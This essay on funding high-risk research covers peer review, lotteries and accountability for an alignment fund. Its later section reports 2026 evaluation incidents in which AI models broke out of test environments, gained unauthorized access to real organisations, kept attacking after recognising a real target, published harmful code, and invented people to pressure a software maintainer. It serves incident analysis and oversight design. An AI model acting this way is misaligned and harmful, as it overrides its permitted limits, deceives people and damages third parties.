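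The scoring scale loses information too. A reviewer who gives one mark for impact must combine how much a result would matter with how likely it is, so a long shot at a breakthrough can get the same low mark as a near-certain minor advance. In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, Franzoni and Stephan (2021) propose that reviewers estimate the possible outcomes, their chances and their value separately. A funder could then identify the long shots and deliberately fund some of them.

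Reviewers also want evidence that a project will work. Panels that fear disappointing results look for what could go wrong and favor applicants who already have preliminary data. Studies of reviewers' scores found that the strength of a proposal's methods counted about twice as much as its potential impact. In effect, the funder asks scientists to do the riskiest part of the work before it pays them.

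Applicants notice which projects funders choose. In a survey of scientists who had won Fast Grants, a private scheme with very quick decisions, 78% said they would change their research significantly if ordinary grant agencies did not constrain them. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) studied the European Research Council (ERC), which the EU set up in 2007 to back high-risk work. It found that young scientists whom the ERC rejected, but who could apply again, published less novel research afterward. A panel's past rejections may therefore be one reason it receives dull proposals.

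### What happened to risky grants

In the largest study of the question, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 cycles of the R01 grant, the NIH's standard award to an independent scientist, between 1980 and 2015. They could not see rejected applications, so they looked at which funded grants were renewed, and about 45% were. They measured risk in four ways from the papers each grant produced, and allowed for differences between scientists, institutions and fields.

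| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore the sources it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Topics new to the scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Topics that nobody else in the same review group is funded to study | 4.0 points lower |

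Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since scientists can be overconfident about their own ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore looked for signs that the penalty was too large. On most measures it was larger for scientists on their first grant and for work in newer areas, where the funder had most to learn. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones mostly went on to produce papers that patents cited more often, as one would expect if risky grants had to meet a higher standard for renewal.

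These are correlations, and some scientists never applied for renewal. The study also measures risk from results, so a grant that produced one excellent paper and one poor one counts as risky, even though the poor paper may just have been careless. The study probably misses the boldest proposals, because every grant in the data had already passed review once.

In the same data, grants on newer topics were renewed more often, by about as much as risky ones were renewed less often. Other studies, however, have found a penalty for novelty. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores. In a Swiss program for groundbreaking collaborations, which funded 114 of 255 applications between 2008 and 2012, scientists with a record of novel papers were less likely to win, according to the researchers' account in Research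 Professional News. The ERC study found the same pattern, especially among young applicants. These findings may be compatible, because a renewal panel judges a new idea that has already produced papers, while the other panels were judging newcomers or untested plans. But they show why a funder shouldn't treat novelty and risk as the same thing.

The evidence on whether funders are becoming more cautious is mixed. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe a study of biomedical papers which found that NIH support has gone disproportionately to ideas of middling age since the 2000s, though not in the 1990s. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risk had stayed about the same.

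The most useful result for a funder that wants to fix its process comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder whose reviewers score proposals alone before a panel meets. Franzoni and a team led by Thomas Feliciani studied ten years of its decisions. Reviewers working alone gave novel and conventional proposals similar marks. After the panel met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same marks. About 21% of proposals were funded overall. The gap is modest, but it arose in the meeting, and a funder can change how its panels meet.

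### Why scientists play safe when funders want risk

Better panels would still depend on what scientists choose to propose. Gross and Bergstrom, in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), offer a mathematical explanation of why scientists avoid risky projects. In their model, a scientist chooses how much risk to take, *r*, and how much effort to make, *e*, each between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), and the average value of a published result is *r*. The expected value is therefore *e* × *r*(1 − *r*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the scientist puts full effort (*e* = 1) into a project with an even chance of failing (*r* = 0.5).

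The scientific community sees only the results of research. If it paid everyone the same, nobody would have a reason to work hard. If it pays for publications, it punishes scientists who worked hard on a risky project and were unlucky, because a failure caused by risk looks like one caused by laziness. Scientists also dislike gambling with their livelihoods. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the system of rewards that scientists would prefer for themselves yields an expected value of 0.203, about a fifth below the maximum of 0.25. A planner who cared only about discovery could reach that maximum by rewarding great results lavishly, but scientists would be worse off.

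In the model, all scientists are identical and each has one project. Gross and Bergstrom prove their result only for the case where effort affects only the chance of publishing, and they support the general case with another numerical example.

It implies that if the community could see effort, it could pay people who worked hard whether or not they succeeded, and the bias against risk would disappear, even if the riskiness of each project stayed hidden. A public funder can't see everything, but unlike a whole discipline, it can visit a team and read its code, failed attempts and progress reports. If it checks that people did the work, it can forgive them when the work fails. If it awards the next grant based on past publications, it brings the bias back.

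### A separate tier for risky work

The simplest remedy is to set aside money for which only risky proposals compete. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) has done this since 2019 in a program called 1000 Ideas, which offers up to €175,000 for two years. Reviewers do not know who the applicants are. Two members of the fund's board score each proposal on its potential to transform a field and the soundness of its approach. An international jury focuses on the best proposals, recommending some for immediate funding and listing others as worthy of funding. The board then draws lots, using sealed letters, to choose about as many more winners from the second group. By 2025 the program had made 107 awards from 1,135 applications.

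Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, surveyed the program's winners and compared their publications with those of scientists in the fund's main grant program. About 21% of the winners who answered said their original approach had failed, 34% said it had not, and 45% were still working. The reported failure rate among finished projects was therefore about 38%, far below the nine in ten of the earlier examples, although 80% of winners had described their idea as having a significant chance of failure. Either the projects were less risky than the winners thought, or the winners judged their own results generously.

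The evaluators' main statistical evidence is that citations varied more among 1000 Ideas winners than among winners in the main program, with a standard deviation of 3.01 against 2.45. Risk-taking should produce a wider spread. They credit the program's funding for this because the spread did not differ significantly between the two programs' rejected applicants. But the gap between those rejected groups was nearly as large, 2.97 against 2.52, even though it was not statistically significant, so the program may attract people whose work is more uneven. Its winners also reported €47.5 million in later grants, almost three times what the program had spent, though scientists good enough to win one competition often win others.

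A separate high-risk tier is easy to cut. FWF held no call in 2023 because it lacked the money, and in its response to the evaluation it promised to continue the program if its budget for 2027 to 2029 allows. Such tiers also tend to be small. In 2021 the NIH made 106 awards under its high-risk programs, equal to 1.4% of its standard grants. A funder can advertise a tier like that without taking more risk in its standard grants.

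### Champions and lotteries

A funder can also give each reviewer a "golden ticket" or "wildcard" to fund one proposal per round, whatever the rest of the panel thinks. The proposal that scored 9, 9 and 3 would then need only one of the reviewers who gave it a 9 to use a ticket on it. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes two versions. Reviewers who must use the ticket before they learn their colleagues' opinions choose more independently, but may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. Those who can wait until after the discussion can rescue a proposal the panel is about to reject, but may be discouraged from doing so after hearing everyone else dislike it.

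The Villum Foundation in Denmark and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany use the rule in some competitions. The NSF has been working toward it but had published no results by October 2025. Simulations suggest that tickets would help unusual proposals, but evidence from actual competitions will accumulate slowly because each round produces only a few awards that the panel would otherwise have refused. Reviewers might also use their tickets for friends. To prevent this, Feliciani suggests requiring a written explanation of why the proposal deserves funding and why the panel would probably turn it down. The explanation would also leave a record for auditors. However, a reviewer who signed the only written defense of a failed project would be easy to blame, so some may prefer never to use the ticket.

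In a partial lottery, the funder draws winners at random from the proposals that reviewers judge good enough. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began allocating its small research grants this way in 2022 and extended the trial to another scheme in autumn 2024. It was still using the method in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2026* (2026). Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, found that applications rose, most of all among Asian and British Asian scholars. The trial aimed to reduce bias and assessors' workload, so its results offer little evidence about risk.

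The Austrian evaluation found that, among proposals that went into the draw, an applicant's past citations mattered less to the outcome and signs of novelty mattered more. Very few proposals reached that stage, and the evaluators call the result only indicative. In Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, a later article on the same program, many winners argue that chance already affects tight competitions through small differences between reviewers, and that a lottery only makes this visible.

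A lottery protects officials from blame fairly well, since nobody picked the project that failed. It does much less for risky research if the panel rejects the strange proposals before the draw. A funder that wants both benefits should set a low bar for feasibility and a high bar for potential importance when deciding which proposals enter the draw.

### Officials who can overrule the panel

ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its program directors depart from the ranking. Goldstein and Kearney analyzed the agency's selection records and project ratings and found that directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, particularly when at least one reviewer rated them highly. A director can thus serve the same purpose as a golden ticket, but for a whole program. These choices show that the directors used their freedom, as some officials do not, but they don't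 prove that the disputed projects succeeded. Franzoni and Veugelers say more research is needed on how such officials choose and stop projects.

The NSF tried a more extreme version. From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research let program officers fund untested ideas without outside review. An evaluation published in 2013 found the program highly successful at producing transformative science, yet officers routinely spent only a small percentage of the money available to them. Franzoni and Veugelers read this as reluctance to take risks, despite a mandate and full freedom to do so. Heavy workloads or a shortage of good ideas could also explain it. Still, it is the clearest warning in this literature that giving officials permission to take risks doesn't make them use it. A funder could ask officers who leave such money unspent to explain why, just as it asks others to explain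 a failure.

### Long awards to people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American medical charity, chooses scientists instead of projects. It supports them for long periods, traditionally seven years, without asking for preliminary results or expecting early ones. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with scientists funded by the NIH, whose grants are shorter and tied to a plan. After their awards, the HHMI scientists moved into more recent topics and further from their previous work, and they produced both more hits and more flops. The extra flops are important evidence that HHMI did more than pick better scientists, since better selection alone should have led to fewer flops.

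The comparison still can't separate the effect of HHMI's terms from the effect of its choice of people. HHMI may have picked adventurous scientists who would have moved into new areas anyway. Its awards also differ from NIH grants in several ways at once, so nobody knows whether the longer funding, the lack of a preliminary data requirement or the patience with failure made the difference.

Long awards to individual researchers also favor people with a track record, which few alignment researchers have because the field is young. These awards suit theorists whose work has no natural milestones, but a public funder that supports one person for seven years makes a large, visible bet on that person's conduct as well as their ideas.

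### Twenty long shots in a fund of sixty

Suppose a public fund has £27 million, as the Alignment Project did, and makes 60 awards of £450,000. It gives 40 to solid projects and reserves 20 for a high-risk tier, in which each project has an independent 10% chance of success. The tier costs £9 million and should produce two successes on average. If the public value of a success is twenty times the project's cost, as in the earlier examples, two successes are worth £18 million, twice the cost of the tier.

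If each of 20 projects has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 12%. A fund that knowingly accepts this risk has made a reasonable bet. But the fund might award five projects a year, with a parliamentary committee judging each year's batch separately. Each batch has a 59% chance of containing no success, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the four batches is 97%. A committee that closes the program after any year without a success will almost certainly close it, even though the program was a reasonable bet.

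| Awards judged together | Chance of no success if each has a 10% chance | Chance of no success if each has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 45% |

The right-hand column shows a bad program, whose projects are too unlikely to succeed to be worth the money. After five failures, a committee could hardly tell it from the good one. Twenty failures are more than five times as likely under the bad program as under the good one, so by then a committee would be right to worry. Yearly verdicts come before a program has enough results to judge.

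Large awards make this worse. A second Austrian program, Emerging Fields, gave €31 million to five of 45 applicants in its first round, according to the *Accompanying process evaluation of FWF's Emerging Fields* (2024). If each of those five projects had the same odds as the long shots above, the round would have a 59% chance of producing no successes.

Research has an advantage over the loans that got the US Energy Department into trouble because, as Franzoni and Stephan point out, most failed research loses only what it cost. The fund can therefore tell a legislator that the tier can lose at most £9 million, provided that none of the 20 projects does harm.

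### What auditors and legislators would need

Before making any awards, the fund would publish the failure rate it expects. It could say that it expects 18 of the 20 projects to miss their goals, and that 16 to 20 failures would be unsurprising. If the estimated 10% success rate is right, the result will fall in that range 96% of the time.

Either too many failures or too few can reflect badly on the fund. Twenty failures fall within the forecast range but should still trigger a close review, for the reason the table gives. Under the forecast, six or more successes would happen only about 1% of the time, and would suggest that officials had filled the tier with safe projects and labeled them high-risk. An auditor should therefore also see a problem in a high-risk program that nearly always succeeds.

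The fund also has to define success in advance. The Austrian evaluators of 1000 Ideas included a chapter headed "Failure as a sign of program success", which asked whether failures could show that the program was working. Their reasoning is fair, since a high-risk program without failures is not taking risks. But if success and failure both count in a program's favor, no result could count against it. A published forecast and a written goal for each project would have given the evaluators something to check the 38% against.

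The funder would then set a review date that nobody can bring forward because of a bad headline. If five awards start each year for four years and each lasts two years, the last project ends five years after the first began, so the review belongs in the sixth year. Until then, annual reports would cover spending and conduct without judging results. Reviewers would also have to read the work, because novel papers take longer to attract citations and tend to appear in less prestigious journals, so an early count of either would mark down the projects the tier exists to fund. However, the ministers who agreed to the date may be gone by the sixth year, and their successors can ignore it.

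Finally, the fund would publish a short report on every project, saying what the team tried, what it found, how much it spent and how the fund chose it. If officials decide which projects to report, the public will see the two successes and a selection of admirable failures. GAO's failed attempt to count DARPA's successes shows why the reports have to cover abandoned projects too. An auditor could read all sixty reports.

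UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's umbrella body for research, already does some of this. In 2026 it published an evaluation of its entire Strategic Priorities Fund. According to UKRI (2026), research councils and their partners ran the programs with a high degree of autonomy, so the center steered mainly by choosing the set of programs. Where that is true, evaluators can hold the center responsible for what it did only by judging the whole set.

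It is much less certain that legislators would accept such a judgment. Congress had budgeted for defaults in the program that backed Solyndra and still held hearings, and the Danish politicians in Nielsen and Moynihan's experiments used performance data mainly to assign blame. A forecast won't stop a determined critic, but it gives a minister a better defense than an excuse made up afterward, and it gives a fair-minded committee member a reason to wait. Committee members who approved the forecast when the fund began would also find it awkward to claim surprise later, which is a good reason to ask several parties to sign it.

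### Can "portfolio" excuse any bad grant?

The portfolio argument is easy to abuse. An official who gave money to a friend, or who funded nonsense, can excuse the grant by saying that nine projects in ten fail. If a fund answers every question about a single grant by pointing to the average, nobody is accountable for individual grants.

A forecast of failures should excuse only honest projects that did not work. It does not excuse a fund that chose a project improperly or a team that did not do what it was paid to do, and both can be checked whatever the result. The success of Peloton's drug did not excuse the Texas cancer agency for skipping its review, and an expected failure must not excuse a skipped review either. A legislator should be free to ask about any grant on the list, and the fund should reply with that grant's file instead of the success rate of the other 59.

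It is harder to tell a long shot from a hopeless idea. An Austrian board member told the evaluators that the fund backs a project "despite it being risky", because the payoff would be large. That suggests an auditor can check whether the file states what the project would achieve if it worked, what would have to be true for it to work, and why the person who approved it thought that possible. Disagreement is normal for unusual ideas, so a reviewer's objection in the file is not a problem in itself, though one that no one answered is worth asking about.

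The fund could also record its estimate of each project's chance of success at the start. If a project given a 10% chance fails, that doesn't show that the official judged it badly. But if an official gives forty projects a 30% chance each and only two succeed, the official's judgment is poor, and the fund should not use the portfolio argument to excuse it. Most officials, however, will make too few awards to be judged this way.

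### When the projects share one assumption

The 12% figure holds only if the 20 projects succeed or fail independently, and alignment projects may not. If they all rest on one assumption with a 50% chance of being true, as in the sixty-project example, the chance that the tier produces nothing rises to 51%.

The fund can reduce this risk by choosing projects that rest on different assumptions. If it splits the 20 projects into two groups of ten, each resting on a separate assumption of this kind, the chance that no project succeeds falls to 31%. With four groups of five it is 19%, most of the way back to 12%. This only requires reviewers to record the main assumption behind each proposal and the fund to limit how many winners can share one. In alignment research, these assumptions might be that human judges can follow a debate between two AI systems, that researchers can read a model's goals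 from its internal workings, or that a method that works on today's models will work on much stronger ones.

Franzoni and Veugelers doubt that this is easy. It is hard to tell how closely two lines of research are related, especially across fields, and a fund that balances its awards will sometimes reject a better proposal because it already has five like it. They think the approach suits programs with a defined mission, where several teams attack one problem in different ways. Alignment research fits that description better than most basic science does, so the difficulty is probably manageable. Any list of shared risks will still miss some. For example, all 20 teams might depend on access to the same company's models, or general progress in AI might overtake them all at once, as ARIA concluded had happened to its own competition.

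The fund should tell applicants when it rejects them for the sake of balance, and its reports should say whether each assumption held. If five projects fail because people cannot judge AI debates reliably, the fund has lost £2.25 million and learned not to support more projects that assume they can. The assumption about stronger models needs the closest attention because several of the others can depend on it without anyone noticing. If Irving is right to doubt it, the tier would have to rely on whatever theoretical work it had funded alongside its experiments.

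## When the research itself causes an incident

A fund that backs high-risk projects can lose only what it spends, as long as no project harms anyone outside the fund. Alignment theory almost never causes such harm, but evaluation research can, because testing whether an AI model can break into a computer network means letting it try. In 2026, several models being tested by AI companies and the British government acted against real people and organizations. A law that tolerates failed experiments does not excuse harm caused by the research itself, and ARIA has a low risk appetite for safety and security breaches.

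### Why a security test can reach real systems

Testers run models under conditions that no customer gets. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most a model can do. Sometimes they also connect the model to the internet, since a human attacker would have access too. A common exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model must find secret information hidden on another machine.

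Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two reasons why such exercises are unusually likely to go wrong. They favor models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. If something goes wrong in one run out of 20,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is 0.5% over 100 runs and 39% over 10,000.

### What happened in 2026

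On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three real organizations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

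Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercise in all four cases. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, but another, Claude Opus 4.7, continued after recognizing that its target was a real company.

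In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic later reran the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly behaved the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The British incident had a different cause, because AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of them, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Nine of those 10 were Mythos 5 runs, about one in five of that model's 43. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure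 the project's maintainer, who refused to approve it.

AISI found no real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It also acknowledged that some of the instructions had wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran, so its general security monitoring caught the activity on July 28, three days after it began. AISI said it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

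### Pausing, changing and carrying on

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| How the problem came to light | A search of old test runs, after OpenAI's disclosure | A security alert about unusual outgoing data |
| First stop | All cyber tests, on the day the search began (July 23) | All related tests, within an hour of the alert (July 28) |
| First public account | July 30 | August 4 |
| Return to testing | By August 31 | Most tests by October 1 |

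Both organizations published an account within a week of discovering a problem. They notified affected parties before publishing, though Anthropic had not yet managed to reach one of its three.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones too. It installed a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked all outside testers that use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the internet off by default, check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable and tell the model what is off limits. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, according to CyberScoop.

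AISI promised to tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring and review how it designs tests before resuming its highest-risk tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that it had made these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The pause lasted about nine weeks. During it, AISI continued to publish, including a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In late October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

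In December AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network had no deliberately planted weakness, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained, so readers could discount the result. The error was fairly easy to admit because it stayed inside a simulation and harmed nobody. But it weakened AISI's most striking finding of the year, and an agency afraid of looking careless could have chosen not to disclose it.

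### Hiding, blaming or investigating

An agency that discovers such an incident can keep quiet, blame someone else or investigate. Anthropic could have kept quiet, because the two organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, and the earliest of the four incidents dated from January.

If an exposed cover-up would damage an agency's reputation three times as much as disclosure, hiding the incident looks better whenever the chance of exposure is below a third. But security tests usually involve several organizations, such as the tester, the model's developer, the company that built the exercise and the owners of the affected systems. If five of them know about an incident and each has an independent 10% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is 41%. One organization's disclosure also makes exposure more likely for the others, because people start looking for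 similar cases.

Anthropic could easily have blamed Irregular, and AISI could easily have blamed Anthropic's model, with some truth in both cases. Anthropic instead invoked a "blameless postmortem culture" and promised to fix the problems as though it alone were responsible. Yet its July account listed several ways in which its incidents compared well with OpenAI's, including that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment.

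In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It now thought the models had reasoned selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. It was also reasonably confident that leaving some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training had been a mistake. Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis, which is believable, but an organization's first account of its own accident is likely to favor the less embarrassing cause.

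Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling records for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of test runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The prospect of an outside investigation improved the company's own search before METR reported anything.

AISI also planned a METR review, although in August they had not settled its scope. Outside judgment is particularly useful when the parties disagree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better in such tests because they are better trained or because they can tell when someone is testing them. The first explanation would reflect much better on a developer.

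Reactions to AISI's openness were mixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the lessons AISI had drawn and called its staff "a good group", according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that other commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. Two months after the disclosure, the Treasury still promised AISI its extra £120 million.

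*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the two companies would not give AISI new models to test. Nothing shows that AISI's disclosure was the reason. OpenAI, at least, seems to have kept cooperating, since AISI ran its December tests with OpenAI's safeguards off. But the reports point to a weakness in AISI's position, its dependence on the goodwill of companies it may embarrass.

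### Do costlier mistakes bring more blame?

*The Honesty Penalty* (Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, 2026), a discussion paper from the Tinbergen Institute in the Netherlands, uses a hypothetical scenario and two laboratory experiments to test the expectation that people hide their worst mistakes most often, because those attract the most blame.

In the scenario, 243 people imagined managing a factory where a mechanic had made a servicing mistake. If the mechanic admitted it, the factory earned $400 that day. On a day without mistakes it would have earned $600 in one version and $10,000 in the other. When the lost profit was larger, participants blamed the mechanic somewhat more (5.2 against 4.6 on a nine-point scale) and awarded a smaller bonus ($674 against $874). Admitting the mistake still paid better than hiding it, since a breakdown with no confession brought a bonus of about $400 in both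 versions.

The laboratory experiments used real money. In the first, 264 people worked in teams of one manager and two workers. The workers did simple tasks under time pressure. Each learned privately whether they had made a mistake and could then report it. The manager chose between an ambitious project, which failed if either worker had made a mistake, and a safe one with a modest payoff. Afterward the manager could dock the workers' pay.

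Workers hid 34% of their mistakes, although hiding them usually cost everyone money, including themselves. Raising the ambitious project's payoff from €10 to €20 did not significantly change how many mistakes workers hid or how much managers punished them. Keeping the same team together for ten rounds did not help either. The second experiment, with 144 people, allowed much larger punishments and compared payoffs of €8 and €40. Workers hid 42% of their mistakes when the payoff was €8 and 44% when it was €40.

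In the first experiment, managers punished a team less when someone had admitted a mistake than when the project failed and nobody had. But a worker who was the only one to report a mistake lost €0.54 on average, compared with €0.09 for a worker who had also made one but let a colleague report. In the second experiment, the gain from hiding a mistake was smaller and not statistically significant.

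The participants were about 20 years old on average and had no careers at stake, so the results may understate how strongly officials react to a costly mistake. The results still suggest that a mild response is not enough to make people report. Punishments were small next to the €2 a worker could gain by letting the manager switch projects, and Sloof and colleagues suspect workers also wanted to look competent. A grantee, a testing company and a funder that share responsibility for a test are in a similar position, since each may hope another will report first.

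### How aviation gets people to report

Aviation deals with punishment and embarrassment separately. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, funds. NASA removes names from the reports and cannot punish anyone. The FAA had started its own reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports the next year.

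A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the violation stays on record. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can recommend changes but cannot write rules or fine anyone, and the law bars people from using its conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

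A crash in 1974 shows what reporting can prevent. An airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the approach instructions in the same way and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The best evidence that protection makes people report incidents comes from Denmark, which in 2001 passed a law offering air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment. They filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in its first year. Reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled, probably because controllers had previously kept quiet. It is harder to show that reporting reduces accidents. Flying has become much safer over the decades, but engines, training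 and collision warnings have improved too.

### Where the aviation model breaks down

The first difficulty is defining recklessness. Aviation can exclude deliberate violations because it has detailed rules, while AI testing had few in the summer of 2026. AISI's decision to leave internet access on was a misjudgment that many other testers shared, but the same decision would look reckless now. A funder therefore has to write down what counts as reckless before it can promise to forgive other mistakes, and update the list after every incident.

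Secrecy is also a bigger problem than in aviation. A pilot who explains a missed altitude helps other pilots avoid the error, but a full account of how a model entered a company's network could help attackers. Anthropic released one lightly edited record of an incident and held back others to protect the organizations affected. Withholding records for this reason is reasonable, but it also lets an agency use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing details. Confidential reporting is harder too, because so few organizations test the most capable models that a report without names may still reveal who wrote it.

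An accident board can demand evidence, but METR needed Anthropic's agreement to get it. The agreement is generous, letting METR see a wide range of records, including some from before and after the incidents, and allowing employees to share confidential information with it. However, the agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides must agree to extend it, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

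METR also tests AI models itself, so it could have the same problem it is investigating. METR (2026) said that it had found no evidence of agents attacking outsiders in a first scan of its own tests. In the same notice, it disclosed two incidents in which outside attackers had targeted its systems. METR is more independent than a company investigating itself but less independent than an accident board.

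A funder that investigates its own grants has the same conflict of interest as Anthropic had in July, because the funder approved the test. It also can't offer the kind of immunity a regulator can. It can promise not to cancel a grant, but that promise doesn't bind the police or the owners of a damaged system. Even aviation has this gap. After two airliners nearly collided over Japan in 2001, prosecutors charged two air traffic controllers, and the courts eventually convicted them.

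### A procedure agreed before anything goes wrong

A funder can settle most of these questions before it awards a grant, when nobody yet knows who will need protecting. The procedure below is inferred from the cases above and has no track record. It would apply only to projects that run capable models with their safeguards off or connect them to outside systems, so a theorist working on a mathematical proof wouldn't have to sign it.

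The funder names an outside investigator in the grant agreement and sets aside money for the investigation. The grantee, the model's developer and any company that builds the test agree in advance to hand over their records. They keep those records for at least a year, because Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. The investigator looks for causes and reports to someone other than the official who approved the grant. A separate inquiry handles suspected misconduct, and the investigator gives it only evidence of concealment or deliberate breaches of the written rules.

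Anyone on the project can halt a test, and the funder can halt every other test that uses the same environment or settings. All other work continues. Stopping the whole program would look decisive, but it would leave new models untested while companies kept releasing them.

The people and organizations affected hear about the incident first. Within seven days, the funder publishes a short factual account, which Anthropic and AISI showed is possible. It says what happened and what remains unknown, but not why the model acted as it did, because early explanations are the most likely to need correcting. A full report follows on a fixed date, perhaps after three months. The investigator decides which details are too dangerous to publish and lists the kinds of information left out.

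**When work resumes.** Along with the first account, the funder publishes the conditions for restarting, as AISI did with its three changes. Someone outside the project checks that the team has met them. If it has not done so after three months, the funder must decide publicly whether to extend the pause or end the work. Without that deadline, a pause can end the project without a public decision, and the funder would never learn whether the research could have continued safely.

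The agreement also needs to protect people who report incidents. A team that reports an unintended incident within, say, ten days keeps its funding during the investigation, and the funder does not count the incident against its next application. A team that hides an incident loses its grant. The protection covers the whole team because, in the Dutch experiments, a worker who reported alone was often worse off because a colleague stayed silent.

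An official could use such a procedure as another way to avoid blame, by answering every question with a list of completed steps. So the agreement should name the person who approved the test's settings, and the full report should state whether that decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. In AISI's case, that would mean asking who last reviewed the decision to allow internet access, and when.
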